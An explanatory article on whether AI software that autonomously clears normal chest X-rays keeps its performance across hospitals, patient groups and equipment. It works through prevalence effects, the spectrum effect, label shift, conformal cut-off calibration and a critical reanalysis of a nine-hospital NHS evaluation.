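# Does a learned notion of normal transfer to new populations and sites?

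## What software that clears normal images does, and what transfer means

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of the heart, lungs, ribs and spine. In most hospitals a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, reads each one and writes a report. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that chest X-rays make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and puts the United Kingdom's shortfall of radiologists at 30%. Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the Lithuanian company Oxipit estimates that the share without abnormalities can reach 80% in primary care. Oxipit is one of several developers of software that picks out normal X-rays so that no radiologist has to read them.

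A normal-clearing classifier is a program that marks some cases as normal, so that nobody examines them further, and forwards the rest to a human or another test. The cleared cases are its default class. Developers train the program on X-rays from particular patients, machines and hospitals, then sell it to other hospitals. The question of transfer is whether its learned notion of normal still holds there.

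### One X-ray, from image to outcome

Oxipit's ChestLink received its European CE mark as a Class IIb medical device in 2022. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* describes it as the first approved imaging software to make a diagnosis without a radiologist. Nash and colleagues point out that British law still requires a human to sign every report. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026).

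The ChestLink software can report a chest X-ray as normal only if the patient is an adult who stood upright while the beam passed from back to front (a posterior-anterior, or PA, view), according to *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* by Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022). Any other image goes to a radiologist. ChestLink checks each accepted image for 75 abnormalities, including fluid in the lungs and tuberculosis, and writes a normal report if it detects none, according to the news item *AI Enters the Radiology Department*.

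Another product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, gives every chest X-ray ten scores between 0 and 100, one for each of ten abnormalities. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, reduced these to a single "normality" score by subtracting the highest of the ten from 100. The highest score on its own is an abnormality score, and the higher it is, the less the image resembles a normal one. If an X-ray scores 12 for a nodule, 7 for an enlarged heart and less for everything else, its abnormality score is 12. The software clears a case if this score is below the cut-off, so it would clear this X-ray at a cut-off of 15 and forward it at a cut-off of 10.

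People choose the cut-off, and the hospital does not always make that choice. Schalekamp and colleagues compared Lunit's recommended setting, meant for finding abnormalities, with a more conservative one of their own. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* evaluates hChestXR, a Turkish program whose maker fixed the cut-off at 50 on a scale of 1 to 100. The researchers could not see scores of 50 or below, so they could not work out how another cut-off would have performed.

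When software takes the highest of a list of abnormality scores, "normal" means only that nothing on the list scored high, and an abnormality missing from the list adds nothing to the score. One of the X-rays that Lunit's program wrongly cleared showed a mass at the root of the lung. Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that the program missed it because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. Other developers train on normality more directly. *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays* (Dyer, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes red dot, a program that the company Behold.ai trained on more than 250,000 labelled X-rays to flag every departure from a written definition of normal. It returns one score between 0 and 1. *Using AI to Identify Chest Radiographs with No Actionable Disease* (Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues,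 2023) describes a research system from Siemens Healthineers that combines the two approaches. It rejects poor-quality images, then runs one classifier on the whole image and others on separate regions such as the heart, the bones and the space around the lungs.

Oxipit's stated policy is to forward an X-ray to a radiologist at the slightest suspicion, and the company expects radiologists to find most of the forwarded patients healthy. The policy makes sense because a radiologist can correct a wrongly forwarded X-ray during routine work, but nobody else reads the X-rays the software clears, so a missed abnormality may be discovered only if the patient returns with symptoms.

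Tuberculosis programmes use computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which scores chest X-rays for signs of that one disease. People who score above the cut-off give sputum for a laboratory test. People who score below it usually do not, so CAD also clears people, though nobody markets it as a detector of normality. A low score is a much narrower claim than "normal", because someone with a broken rib or an enlarged heart can correctly get a low score. "No sign of tuberculosis" covers one of ChestLink's 75 findings, while hChestXR's "No Findings" means that eight particular abnormalities are absent. Researchers can check the tuberculosis claim against a sputum test, whereas the reference standard for "normal" (what a study accepts as the truth) is nearly always the opinion of radiologists.

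### Measuring the result

Imagine 1,000 X-rays, half of them truly abnormal, and a cautious program.

| | Forwarded | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly abnormal | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Truly normal | 310 | 190 | 500 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The figures are invented but realistic. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports four measures from five British hospital sites (97%, 35%, 20% and 94%), and the corresponding figures below are close to them.

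Prevalence is the share of all cases that are abnormal, here 50%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal cases that the software forwards, 490 of 500, or 98%. Specificity is the share of normal cases that it clears, 190 of 500, or 38%. Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single row of the table, so neither changes merely because a hospital sees more or fewer sick people.

The clearance rate is the share of all cases that the software clears, 200 of 1,000, or 20%. People often confuse it with specificity, which is nearly twice as high here. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared cases that are truly normal, 190 of 200, or 95%. The miss share is the other 5% of cleared cases, which are abnormal even though the software's sensitivity is 98%. All three measures combine counts from the two rows, so they depend on prevalence.

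Authors also divide the misses by different totals. Siemens's system cleared 47 X-rays that showed actionable disease. Mansoor and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.3% because they divide by all 14,057 X-rays in the study. The same 47 make up 1.1% of the X-rays with actionable disease and 1.6% of the cleared ones. The 1.6% figure is the relevant one for a patient whose X-ray the software has cleared.

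The choice of positive class, which is what a test is meant to detect, causes worse confusion. The definitions above treat abnormal as positive, but some authors and vendors treat normal as positive, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* (Mansoor, Schmuecking and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the Siemens study, reports a sensitivity of 29.1% and a specificity of 98.9%. Under the definitions above, the sensitivity was 98.9% and the specificity 29.1%. Schalekamp and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their abstract gives a sensitivity of 92% for normal X-rays at the vendor's cut-off, and a later table lists the same 92% as specificity, next to a sensitivity of 74% for abnormal X-rays.

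Marketing copy is even less precise. The press release *Oxipit Chestlink Autonomous AI Application Misses No Critical Findings* (2022) describes ChestLink as identifying normal studies at 99.8% sensitivity, and Sectra's marketplace page, *Oxipit*, uses the same phrase with 99.9%. In the Finnish study behind the press release, 99.8% was the sensitivity for significant disease. ChestLink cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays in that study, rather than almost all of them, as the phrase literally implies.

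Such mistakes also appear in reviews. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) lists Schalekamp's 92% in a column of sensitivities where the other rows count abnormal X-rays as positive. It also gives 28% as the share of all X-rays that the software cleared in a Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023). That 28% was the specificity. The software, which was ChestLink according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*, cleared 120 normal and 10 abnormal X-rays out of 1,529, a clearance rate of 8.5%. In an unfamiliar paper, a reader can identify the specificity by looking for the share of normal X-rays that the software cleared, which is usually the lower figure for a cautious program.

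### What counts as normal

All these measures require X-rays that have already been sorted into normal and abnormal, and there is no agreed way to do that. For example, if a 75-year-old woman comes in with a cough and her X-ray shows clear lungs, worn vertebrae and a pacemaker, it could be labelled either way.

Her X-ray is abnormal for two reasons under Behold.ai's definition. Dyer and colleagues told their radiologists to call an image normal only if the lungs, bones, upper abdomen and other regions showed no abnormality, and if it contained no medical device except the leads of a heart monitor. The image also had to be of good quality, so an X-ray counted as abnormal if the patient had turned slightly or had not breathed in deeply enough. "Sub-optimal image" was the most common specific label in their data, on 14% of the X-rays.

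A looser definition of normal allows harmless changes. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises a later study in which the Danish group used such a definition. It covered X-rays that were "completely normal", with no findings, and those that were "unremarkable", with findings only from a list of harmless ones agreed beforehand. Schalekamp and colleagues have a similar category, "clinically irrelevant", which includes worn vertebrae and medical devices, so the woman's X-ray could pass under this kind of definition.

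Mansoor and colleagues ask whether anything in the image calls for action. They listed what can go wrong in each region of the chest and divided the list into actionable and non-actionable findings. Surgical clips, worn bones and a winding aorta count as "no actionable disease", but a pacemaker does not. The software should therefore forward the woman's X-ray, though for a different reason than under Behold.ai's rule.

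Her own doctor might well call the X-ray normal for her. Nash and colleagues observe that a normal image of a healthy young person may differ from one of an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, and that after an operation the reader must separate expected changes from those that need urgent treatment. "Normal for this patient" is probably the definition closest to what clinicians want, but it is the hardest for software to apply because it depends on facts outside the image. Behold.ai's program processes only the pixels, and Lunit's does not use earlier X-rays.

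Oxipit's ChestLink uses another definition of normal. It is meant to clear X-rays that would look normal to any given radiologist. That is a sensible target for a cautious program, but it also depends on human opinion. When two radiologists independently read each of Dyer and colleagues' X-rays, they agreed on normal or abnormal for only 82%.

The definition of abnormal has a large effect on the numbers. In Schalekamp and colleagues' study, the software cleared 314 of 1,670 X-rays at the conservative cut-off. We can use the study's counts to compare the results for those 314 under three definitions of abnormal, each of which counts any milder finding as normal.

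| What counts as abnormal | Truly normal X-rays | Specificity | Misses among the 314 | Miss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 479 | 53% | 60 | 19% |
| A clinically relevant finding, or worse | 811 | 37% | 15 | 5% |
| An urgent or critical finding | 1,150 | 27% | 4 | 1% |

The software's output was the same in every row. With the loosest definition, it looks very safe but clears barely a quarter of the normal X-rays. With the strictest, nearly a fifth of the X-rays it clears are cleared by mistake. The paper gives slightly different NPVs for the lower two rows, 94% and 98%, because its calculation excludes the milder findings.

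If a hospital sets its cut-off by the misses it can tolerate, its clearance rate will also depend on which findings count as misses. Suppose it accepts misses in up to 5% of the X-rays cleared. If only urgent and critical findings count, the vendor's cut-off is good enough. It cleared 753 X-rays, 45% of the total, and 28 of those (4%) were misses. If every clinically relevant finding counts, that cut-off gives a miss share of 14%, so the hospital has to use the conservative one, which clears 19%. If every finding counts, neither cut-off meets the 5% limit.

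In Keski-Filppula and colleagues' study of ChestLink in the Finnish city of Oulu, the number of misses depended heavily on a judgement made afterwards. Of the 1,701 X-rays that ChestLink cleared, 156 conflicted with the original radiologist's report. Two radiologists reviewed these and dismissed 147 as insignificant or over-diagnosed, including healed rib fractures and slight thickening of the lining of the lung. That left nine misses, and the share of cleared X-rays counted as misses fell from 9% to 0.5%. Most of the dismissals sound reasonable for primary care, where the X-ray is meant to rule out treatable disease. But Keski-Filppula and colleagues also classed findings visible only in the side view as insignificant because ChestLink could not yet analyse side views, which excuses the software for a limitation that would still affect patients.

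A notion of normal can fail to transfer even if the software and the patients stay the same, because the new hospital defines "normal" differently. Nash and colleagues want a professional consensus or a regulator to set the definition before hospitals use such software, and they want manufacturers to disclose the definition they used in training.

### Four ways in which a new site can differ

A shift is a difference between the cases used to build or tune a system and the cases it is now used on. A population shift is a change in who the patients are. For example, Lunit trained its program on 262,445 X-rays of adults, and *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested it on children, whose chests differ from those of the adults.

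A prevalence shift is a change in how common disease is. ChestLink correctly cleared 7.8% of X-rays in Plesner and colleagues' whole Danish sample and, according to RSNA, 11.6% of those from outpatients. Normal X-rays are more common among outpatients, so the software could clear a larger share.

Equipment shifts come from differences in the machines and in how their images are processed. In the Siemens study, 96% of the test X-rays came from Samsung machines. The result may well hold for other manufacturers' machines, but the study included too few of their images to provide much evidence.

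Protocol shifts come from working practice, such as which views staff take or how patients stand. In the Siemens study, Mansoor and colleagues ran the same software on the same patients with and without the side view. With both views it correctly cleared 2,891 X-rays and missed 47. With the front view alone it correctly cleared 2,290 and missed 56. A clinic that takes only front views would therefore get less help and more errors from the same software. Changes in reporting habits also count as protocol shifts. Nash and colleagues list changes in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of declining performance, and such changes alter the reference standard but not the images.

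In practice, moving software to a new site or population usually involves several shifts at once. Danish outpatients probably differ from inpatients in age, in the kind of illness they have, and in how often they are ill.

### Ranking, cut-off and results

"Does it transfer?" can mean three things, and a system can pass on one and fail on another.

One is the ranking of cases by score, which transfers if abnormal cases at the new site still tend to score higher than normal ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Schalekamp and colleagues found an AUC of 0.93 at one of their two hospitals and 0.91 at the other. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a new X-ray machine added ten points to every score.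 It also averages over every possible cut-off, but the software clears only images at the low end of the scale, so two sites with equal AUCs can still differ there.

Separately, the cut-off transfers if the same number still gives about the same sensitivity and specificity. If every score rises by ten points, a cut-off of 15 clears only the X-rays that would previously have scored below 5. The software then forwards many more normal cases to radiologists, which wastes their time but harms few patients. If every score falls by ten points, it clears everything that would previously have scored below 25, including more abnormal X-rays.

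Dyer and colleagues' figures for age resemble the wasteful case. The AUC was 0.92 for patients aged 18 to 30 and 0.90 for those in their eighties, so the software ranked abnormal X-rays above normal ones almost as well in the older group as in the younger. Yet by their counts, it cleared 139 of the 220 normal X-rays in the younger group and at most one of the 75 in the older group. Normal X-rays evidently score higher in older patients than in younger ones, so a single cut-off cannot work equally well for both groups.

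A hospital and its patients experience the results at a site, which are its clearance rate and miss share. These depend on prevalence as well as on the ranking and the cut-off. Suppose the program in the table of 1,000 cases moves to a clinic where 100 patients in 1,000 are abnormal, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It now clears 344 X-rays instead of 200, and 2 of them are misses instead of 10. The miss share drops from 5% to 0.6%, although neither the ranking nor the cut-off has improved. The clearance rate can also hold steady after a move even though the cut-off has slipped, if a change in prevalence happens to offset the slip.

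Keski-Filppula and colleagues mention in passing that, in tests on about a million X-rays, ChestLink cleared between 10% and 55% of the normal ones, depending on the dataset. Prevalence alone cannot explain such a wide range, because the figure counts only normal X-rays. If the cut-off was the same throughout, either normal chests scored differently across datasets or the labellers disagreed about which chests were normal.

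## What changes in disease frequency do to a fixed classifier

Prevalence strongly and predictably affects the clearance rate and the miss share. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, two short formulas give both figures for any site from its prevalence.

Cleared X-rays come from two groups. Normal X-rays make up 1 − prevalence of all cases, and the software clears a share of them equal to its specificity. Abnormal X-rays make up the rest, and it clears 1 − sensitivity of those. Adding the two gives

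clearance rate = specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence.

The last term is the misses, so

miss share = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ clearance rate.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35%, the figures Storey and colleagues measured in British hospitals, classifies 1,000 X-rays at each of three sites.

| Prevalence | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Clearance rate | Miss share |
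|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 305 | 4 | 31% | 1.3% |
| 47% | 186 | 14 | 20% | 7% |
| 72% | 98 | 22 | 12% | 18% |

Prevalences like these occur in practice. The prevalence calculated from the British figures is 47%, and 72% of the X-rays in Plesner and colleagues' Danish sample were abnormal. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, an evaluation of similar software, 12% of the X-rays (64 of 522) were abnormal.

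Between the 13% site and the 72% site, misses rise more than fivefold while correctly cleared X-rays fall by two-thirds, so the miss share rises fourteenfold. The odds that a cleared X-ray is abnormal equal the odds that any X-ray at the site is abnormal, multiplied by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. For this classifier the multiplier is about 0.086, so clearance cuts the odds of disease roughly twelvefold at every site. The same reduction leaves much more disease among cleared patients where disease is common than where it is rare. Lowering the miss share at the 72% site to 1.3% without losing specificity would require a sensitivity of 99.8%.

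Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that AI systems are robust to differences in population, because reported performances were comparable even though the share of normal X-rays was 29% in their study, 28% in the Danish one and 46–48% in the Finnish one. However, 8% of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared were misses in Denmark, against 0.5% in Finland. Had the Danish sensitivity and specificity held in Finland, the lower disease prevalence alone would have reduced the share of misses to about 3.5%. Most of the remaining gap probably arose because the Finnish reviewers dismissed nearly all of the apparent misses.

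### Why sensitivity does not stay fixed

A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on which people with and without the disease are tested. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of tissue samples and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, explains that sensitivity varies with the severity of the disease, and specificity with the other conditions that people without the disease have. This contradicts the usual textbook position, given in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, that the two are "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes".

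As an invented example, suppose the software forwards 99% of X-rays with an obvious abnormality, such as a lung half full of fluid, and 85% of those with a subtle one, such as a small nodule behind a rib. At a hospital where 85% of the abnormal X-rays are obvious, its sensitivity is 97%. At a clinic where only 35% are obvious, its sensitivity is 90%, even though it would treat any given X-ray the same way in both places. Storey and colleagues found that most of the missed findings involved subtle or overlapping lesions.

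This is an example of the spectrum effect, the variation in a test's performance between groups of patients. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated it for a disease defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, as diabetes is defined by a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more. A test measures the quantity with some error, so it mostly misclassifies people close to the threshold. When the simulation lowered the population's average, fewer people had the disease, and those who did were closer to the threshold. Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, each varying by about 30% over the simulated range.

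Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a test for bacterial infection in a general practice where 10% of patients have one. A study that compared hospital patients with controls from another clinic found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, while a study in the general population found 72% and 92%. They calculate that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the hospital figures and a 50% chance by the general-population figures. The relative change is larger for negative results, where the miss share, by the formula above, rises from 0.3% to 3.3%.

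If sensitivity is 90% instead of 97% at the 13% site in the table, misses rise from 4 to 13 per 1,000 X-rays and the miss share rises from 1.3% to about 4%. That is still lower than the miss share at the 47% site, but a clinic that relied on the British sensitivity would underestimate its misses by a factor of three.

Real tests do not always behave like the simulation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled data, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. If that held for chest X-rays, a drop in prevalence from 47% to 13% would add between 3 and 17 points to specificity. The software would clear more normal X-rays but miss just as many abnormal ones.

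Harmless changes can instead lower specificity. In the evaluation with 522 X-rays, the software mistook nipple shadows for disease, and old rib fractures and small, long-standing nodules probably caused other false alarms. Scars from past tuberculosis are another likely cause. In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, a program with 97% sensitivity and 79% specificity overall performed differently in people who had previously had tuberculosis. If old scars cut specificity at the 13% site from 35% to 20%, the software would clear 18% of X-rays instead of 31%. It would miss the same 4 patients per 1,000, but the miss share would rise to 2.2% because the software would clear fewer normal X-rays.

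### Label shift and covariate shift

The formulas hold exactly under label shift, in which only the mix of classes changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector that a clinic trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. By January, it is flagging 5% of patients. If pneumonia and healthy chests each look the same in January as in August, only their frequencies have changed. Lipton and colleagues prove that sensitivity and specificity then stay the same. The detector's output depends only on the image, and the images within each class have not changed.

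Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but the chance that a given image is abnormal stays the same. An X-ray with a 2% chance of being abnormal at the old site has a 2% chance at the new one, though the new site may see many more X-rays like it. Researchers also use the term more loosely for any change in the images, including one caused by a new scanner.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift, in the loose sense |
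|---|---|---|
| Ranking | AUC stays the same | AUC may rise or fall |
| Cut-off | Same sensitivity and specificity, though another cut-off may now suit the site better | Sensitivity and specificity may both change |
| Results | Clearance rate and miss share follow the formulas | Nobody can calculate the miss share from the old sensitivity and specificity |

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested the effects of label shift on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then varied the class ratio in the test data from 1:1 to 10:1. The AUC held steady, but cut-offs tuned on the balanced data were no longer optimal, and the networks' scores became unreliable as probabilities.

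The loss of calibration matters if a hospital clears every X-ray whose probability of being abnormal is below a threshold such as 2%. By Bayes' rule, the same image that has a true probability of 2% at the 13% site would have one of 11% at the 47% site and 26% at the 72% site. Godau and colleagues' correction adjusts the scores using only an estimate of local prevalence, with no labelled local images. It assumes that nothing else has changed, and they still consider a test on local data indispensable. Among 53 papers that used the same datasets, they found only one that mentioned recalibration.

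Lipton and colleagues estimate the new prevalence from the software's own output. With two classes, their method amounts to solving the clearance formula for prevalence:

prevalence = (specificity − clearance rate) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A hospital cannot tell from the clearance rate alone whether prevalence has changed or the classifier's scores have shifted. For example, the classifier in the table might move from the 47% site to a new hospital and clear 25% of the X-rays there instead of 20%. If this is label shift, the new prevalence is 31% and the miss share has fallen to about 4%. But a new X-ray machine that lowers every score could also raise the clearance rate to 25%. If prevalence were still 47%, with specificity up to 42% and sensitivity down to 94%, the miss share would be 11%.

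Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, try to separate the two explanations without labels. Their method estimates the new prevalence as if only the class mix had changed, and resamples the old data to match. It then compares the resampled images with the new ones, using a network that learned general image features without diagnoses. If the images still differ, something besides prevalence has changed. With 1,000 test images, the method correctly identified pure prevalence shifts in 95% of trials and mixed shifts in 85%.

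Monitoring the scores alone is much less effective. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of scanners in sets of 250 mammography exams, comparing scores detected the change in only 25% of trials, while comparing features from trained networks detected it in at least 80%. They created all their shifts by resampling public datasets, so a real move between hospitals may be harder to diagnose. Their method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it does not measure how many cases the classifier misses.

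Pure label shift is probably rare for a class as broad as "abnormal". *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the prevalence of a disease's causes varies between sites. Many abnormal X-rays may be due to heart failure at one hospital and tuberculosis at another, and the two conditions look different on an X-ray. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) use the term manifestation shift for a change in how a condition shows up in the body, which is close to the spectrum effect. They also describe annotation shift, in which two sites would label the same image differently, for example because they define "normal" differently. They see no clear solution to annotation shift and suggest that people may have to relabel some of the images.

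### How many cleared X-rays somebody has to check

A hospital that wants to claim a low miss share needs people to read X-rays that the software has cleared. If they check n of them and the true miss share is m, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets such a chance equal to 5% to get an upper 95% bound, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or very nearly 3/n. Zero misses among 300 cleared X-rays therefore gives an upper bound of 1%, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 X-rays with no misses. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

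Here, n counts only cleared X-rays. To collect 3,000 of them, the classifier in the table would have to process about 15,000 X-rays at the 47% site and 25,000 at the 72% site. Small pilots are weak evidence because even if 1.3% of cleared X-rays are misses, a check of 100 cleared X-rays has a 28% chance of finding none.

Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before they trust a count of zero. If the radiologists who check cleared X-rays spot only half of the misses, the bound doubles to about 6/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. A hospital that wants a bound of 1 in 1,000 for patients over 80 needs about 3,000 checked X-rays from that age group.

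The bound also does not transfer to a site with a different prevalence. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 negative results at the site with 13% prevalence becomes 17 in 1,000 at the site with 72% prevalence.

### Choosing the cut-off on local cases

A hospital can use the same kind of bound to choose its cut-off. *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) does this for software that scores head CT scans for bleeding, tumours and other major abnormalities. The method sorts scans into a low-risk group (corresponding to the cleared cases), a high-risk group and an uncertain group for which the software makes no prediction.

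The hospital first collects recent local scans and has experts label them. It then sets a target, say an NPV of 95%, which means that at most 5% of scans scoring below the cut-off can be abnormal. For each cut-off it tries, it counts the abnormal scans below it and calculates an upper 95% confidence bound on the share of these scans that are abnormal. If 300 labelled scans score below 20 and 6 of them are abnormal, the observed share is 2% and the upper bound is about 4%, so a cut-off of 20 passes. If 400 score below 25 and 16 are abnormal, the observed share of 4% is within the limit, but the upper bound is about 6%, so a cut-off of 25 fails.

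The method guarantees that, with a probability the hospital chooses, the NPV among future cleared scans will be at least the target. It works with any model, because a poor one clears fewer scans. The guarantee applies to the average over all cleared patients, so the proportion of cleared patients who have the disease can still be much higher in one group.

It also requires future scans to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that the order of the combined series carries no information. The hospital cannot observe its future miss share and has to infer it from the labelled scans, which fails if the new scans come from a different pool. The training scans can come from a different pool, so a hospital can calibrate software developed elsewhere. But if it calibrates at a prevalence of 13% and an outbreak raises prevalence to 47%, the miss share of the classifier in the table rises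 from 1.3% to 7%, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Something similar happened in Angelopoulos and colleagues' tests. They calibrated on 3,000 scans from a set of 9,122 at Massachusetts General Hospital, labelled from the text of radiology reports. The NPV was on target for the rest of that set, but the guarantee failed on another 827 scans from the same hospital, labelled with great care by a neuroradiologist with more than 30 years' experience. They attribute this to the calibration data containing more negatives, because report-based labels are more likely to miss abnormalities.

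An NPV target also does not determine how many sick patients the software clears. At a prevalence of 13%, software that clears 80% of all X-rays meets a 95% target if 5% of the X-rays it clears are abnormal, but it then clears 31% of all abnormal X-rays.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, found a comparable gap in a different conformal guarantee. Their system gives each patient a set of outcomes it cannot rule out, and releases the patient without review if the set contains only the good outcome. The guarantee concerns coverage, the share of patients whose true outcome is in their set. They tested the system on 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. For one of their two models, correcting for local prevalence cut the share of patients needing human review from 100% to 43%. Coverage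 stayed at 91%, just above the 90% target, but the system released 39% of the patients who died. Coverage could stay high despite these errors because it is averaged over all patients, 77% of whom survived.

Calibrating on the abnormal cases alone gives a guarantee about sensitivity instead. This guarantee should hold under a pure label shift, since the scores of abnormal cases do not change, though the spectrum effect can still break it. Li and colleagues show that a 90% guarantee requires at least nine abnormal cases, and by the same formula 97% requires 33 and 99% requires 99. With fewer, the method sends every case that might be abnormal to a human. Their calibration samples of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, and 96% of patients went back to human review. A hospital with 13% prevalence would have to label about 760 X-rays to find 99 abnormal ones.

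## Tests on stored chest X-rays from many hospitals

Most of the direct evidence on transfer comes from retrospective tests. Researchers run the software on X-rays that hospitals took months or years earlier and compare its output with the readings of a panel of radiologists or with the original reports. Such a test can cover many hospitals cheaply and puts no patient at risk. Its result describes only the version tested, and vendors keep releasing new ones.

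### Nine English hospitals

In August 2022, Dyer and colleagues reported a test of red dot version 2.2 on 4,060 X-rays from nine NHS hospitals in England. All ten authors list Behold.ai, which makes the software, as their affiliation. The software classified 751 X-rays (18.5%) as normal, of which 28 were abnormal. Its sensitivity was almost 99% and its specificity was 40%.

The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages. The last column gives the predicted miss share for each site, assuming the overall sensitivity and specificity hold there exactly.

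| Site | X-rays | Share normal | Clearance rate | Cleared | Misses | Specificity | Predicted miss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,027 | 36% | 14.7% | 151 | 9 | 38% | 5% |
| 2 | 937 | 37% | 20.9% | 196 | 13 | 52% | 5% |
| 3 | 476 | 57% | 25.4% | 121 | 0 | 45% | 2% |
| 4 | 399 | 15% | 3.5% | 14 | 0 | 23% | 15% |
| 5 | 317 | 75% | 30.6% | 97 | 3 | 39% | 1% |
| 6 | 288 | 66% | 25.3% | 73 | 1 | 38% | 2% |
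| 7 | 252 | 69% | 22.6% | 57 | 2 | 32% | 1% |
| 8 | 248 | 40% | 12.5% | 31 | 0 | 31% | 4% |
| 9 | 102 | 42% | 3.9% | 4 | 0 | 9% | 4% |

The clearance rate varied between sites from 3.5% to 30.6%, mostly because the share of normal X-rays varied from 15% to 75%. Dyer and colleagues found no significant difference in negative predictive value between the sites and concluded that the software "would perform well in any NHS institution".

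The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if sensitivity and specificity had transferred perfectly, the NPV should have ranged from about 85% at site 4 to 99% at site 5, because the hospitals had such different shares of abnormal X-rays. The study had too few cleared X-rays to detect that difference. Site 4 had 14, and even if 15% of such X-rays were really abnormal, there would be a 10% chance of finding no abnormal ones among 14.

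The paper reports an NPV of 100%, with no confidence interval, for each of the four sites that had no misses. By the bound for zero counts, the true miss share could be as high as 2.4% at site 3, 9% at site 8, 19% at site 4 and 53% at site 9. A study needs roughly 550 cleared X-rays from each of two hospitals to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss shares of 8% and 4%, but no site supplied more than 196.

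Site 9 was an outlier. The software cleared only four X-rays there, although the share of normal X-rays was unremarkable, at 42%. The small sample, which Dyer and colleagues suggest may be to blame, is an unlikely explanation. If the software really cleared 40% of normal X-rays at site 9, the chance of its clearing four or fewer of the 43 normal X-rays would be about one in 100,000. Even at site 4's rate of 23%, the chance would be about 2%. Site 9 also had the lowest AUC of the nine sites, 0.83 against 0.87 to 0.95 elsewhere. Something at that hospital made the software misclassify normal chests as abnormal, but the study doesn't show whether it was the machines, the patients' ages or the way staff took the images. The misclassified X-rays went to a radiologist, so the error at least led only to unnecessary work.

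Age had a larger effect than hospital. The software cleared 50.7% of X-rays from patients aged 18 to 30, 35.2% from those in their forties, 11% from those in their sixties, 0.2% (1 of 591) from those in their eighties, and none of the 142 from those over 90. Dyer and colleagues attribute the decline to a real increase in disease, and note that the radiologists knew each patient's age when they labelled the images. Disease explains only part of the decline, because specificity also fell, from 63% in the youngest group to 25% for patients in their sixties and 11% for those in their seventies.

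The software had no misses among patients over 70, but it cleared only 27 of their X-rays, so the true share of misses could be as high as 10%. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would learn very little about safety from this study and would probably get little use out of the software.

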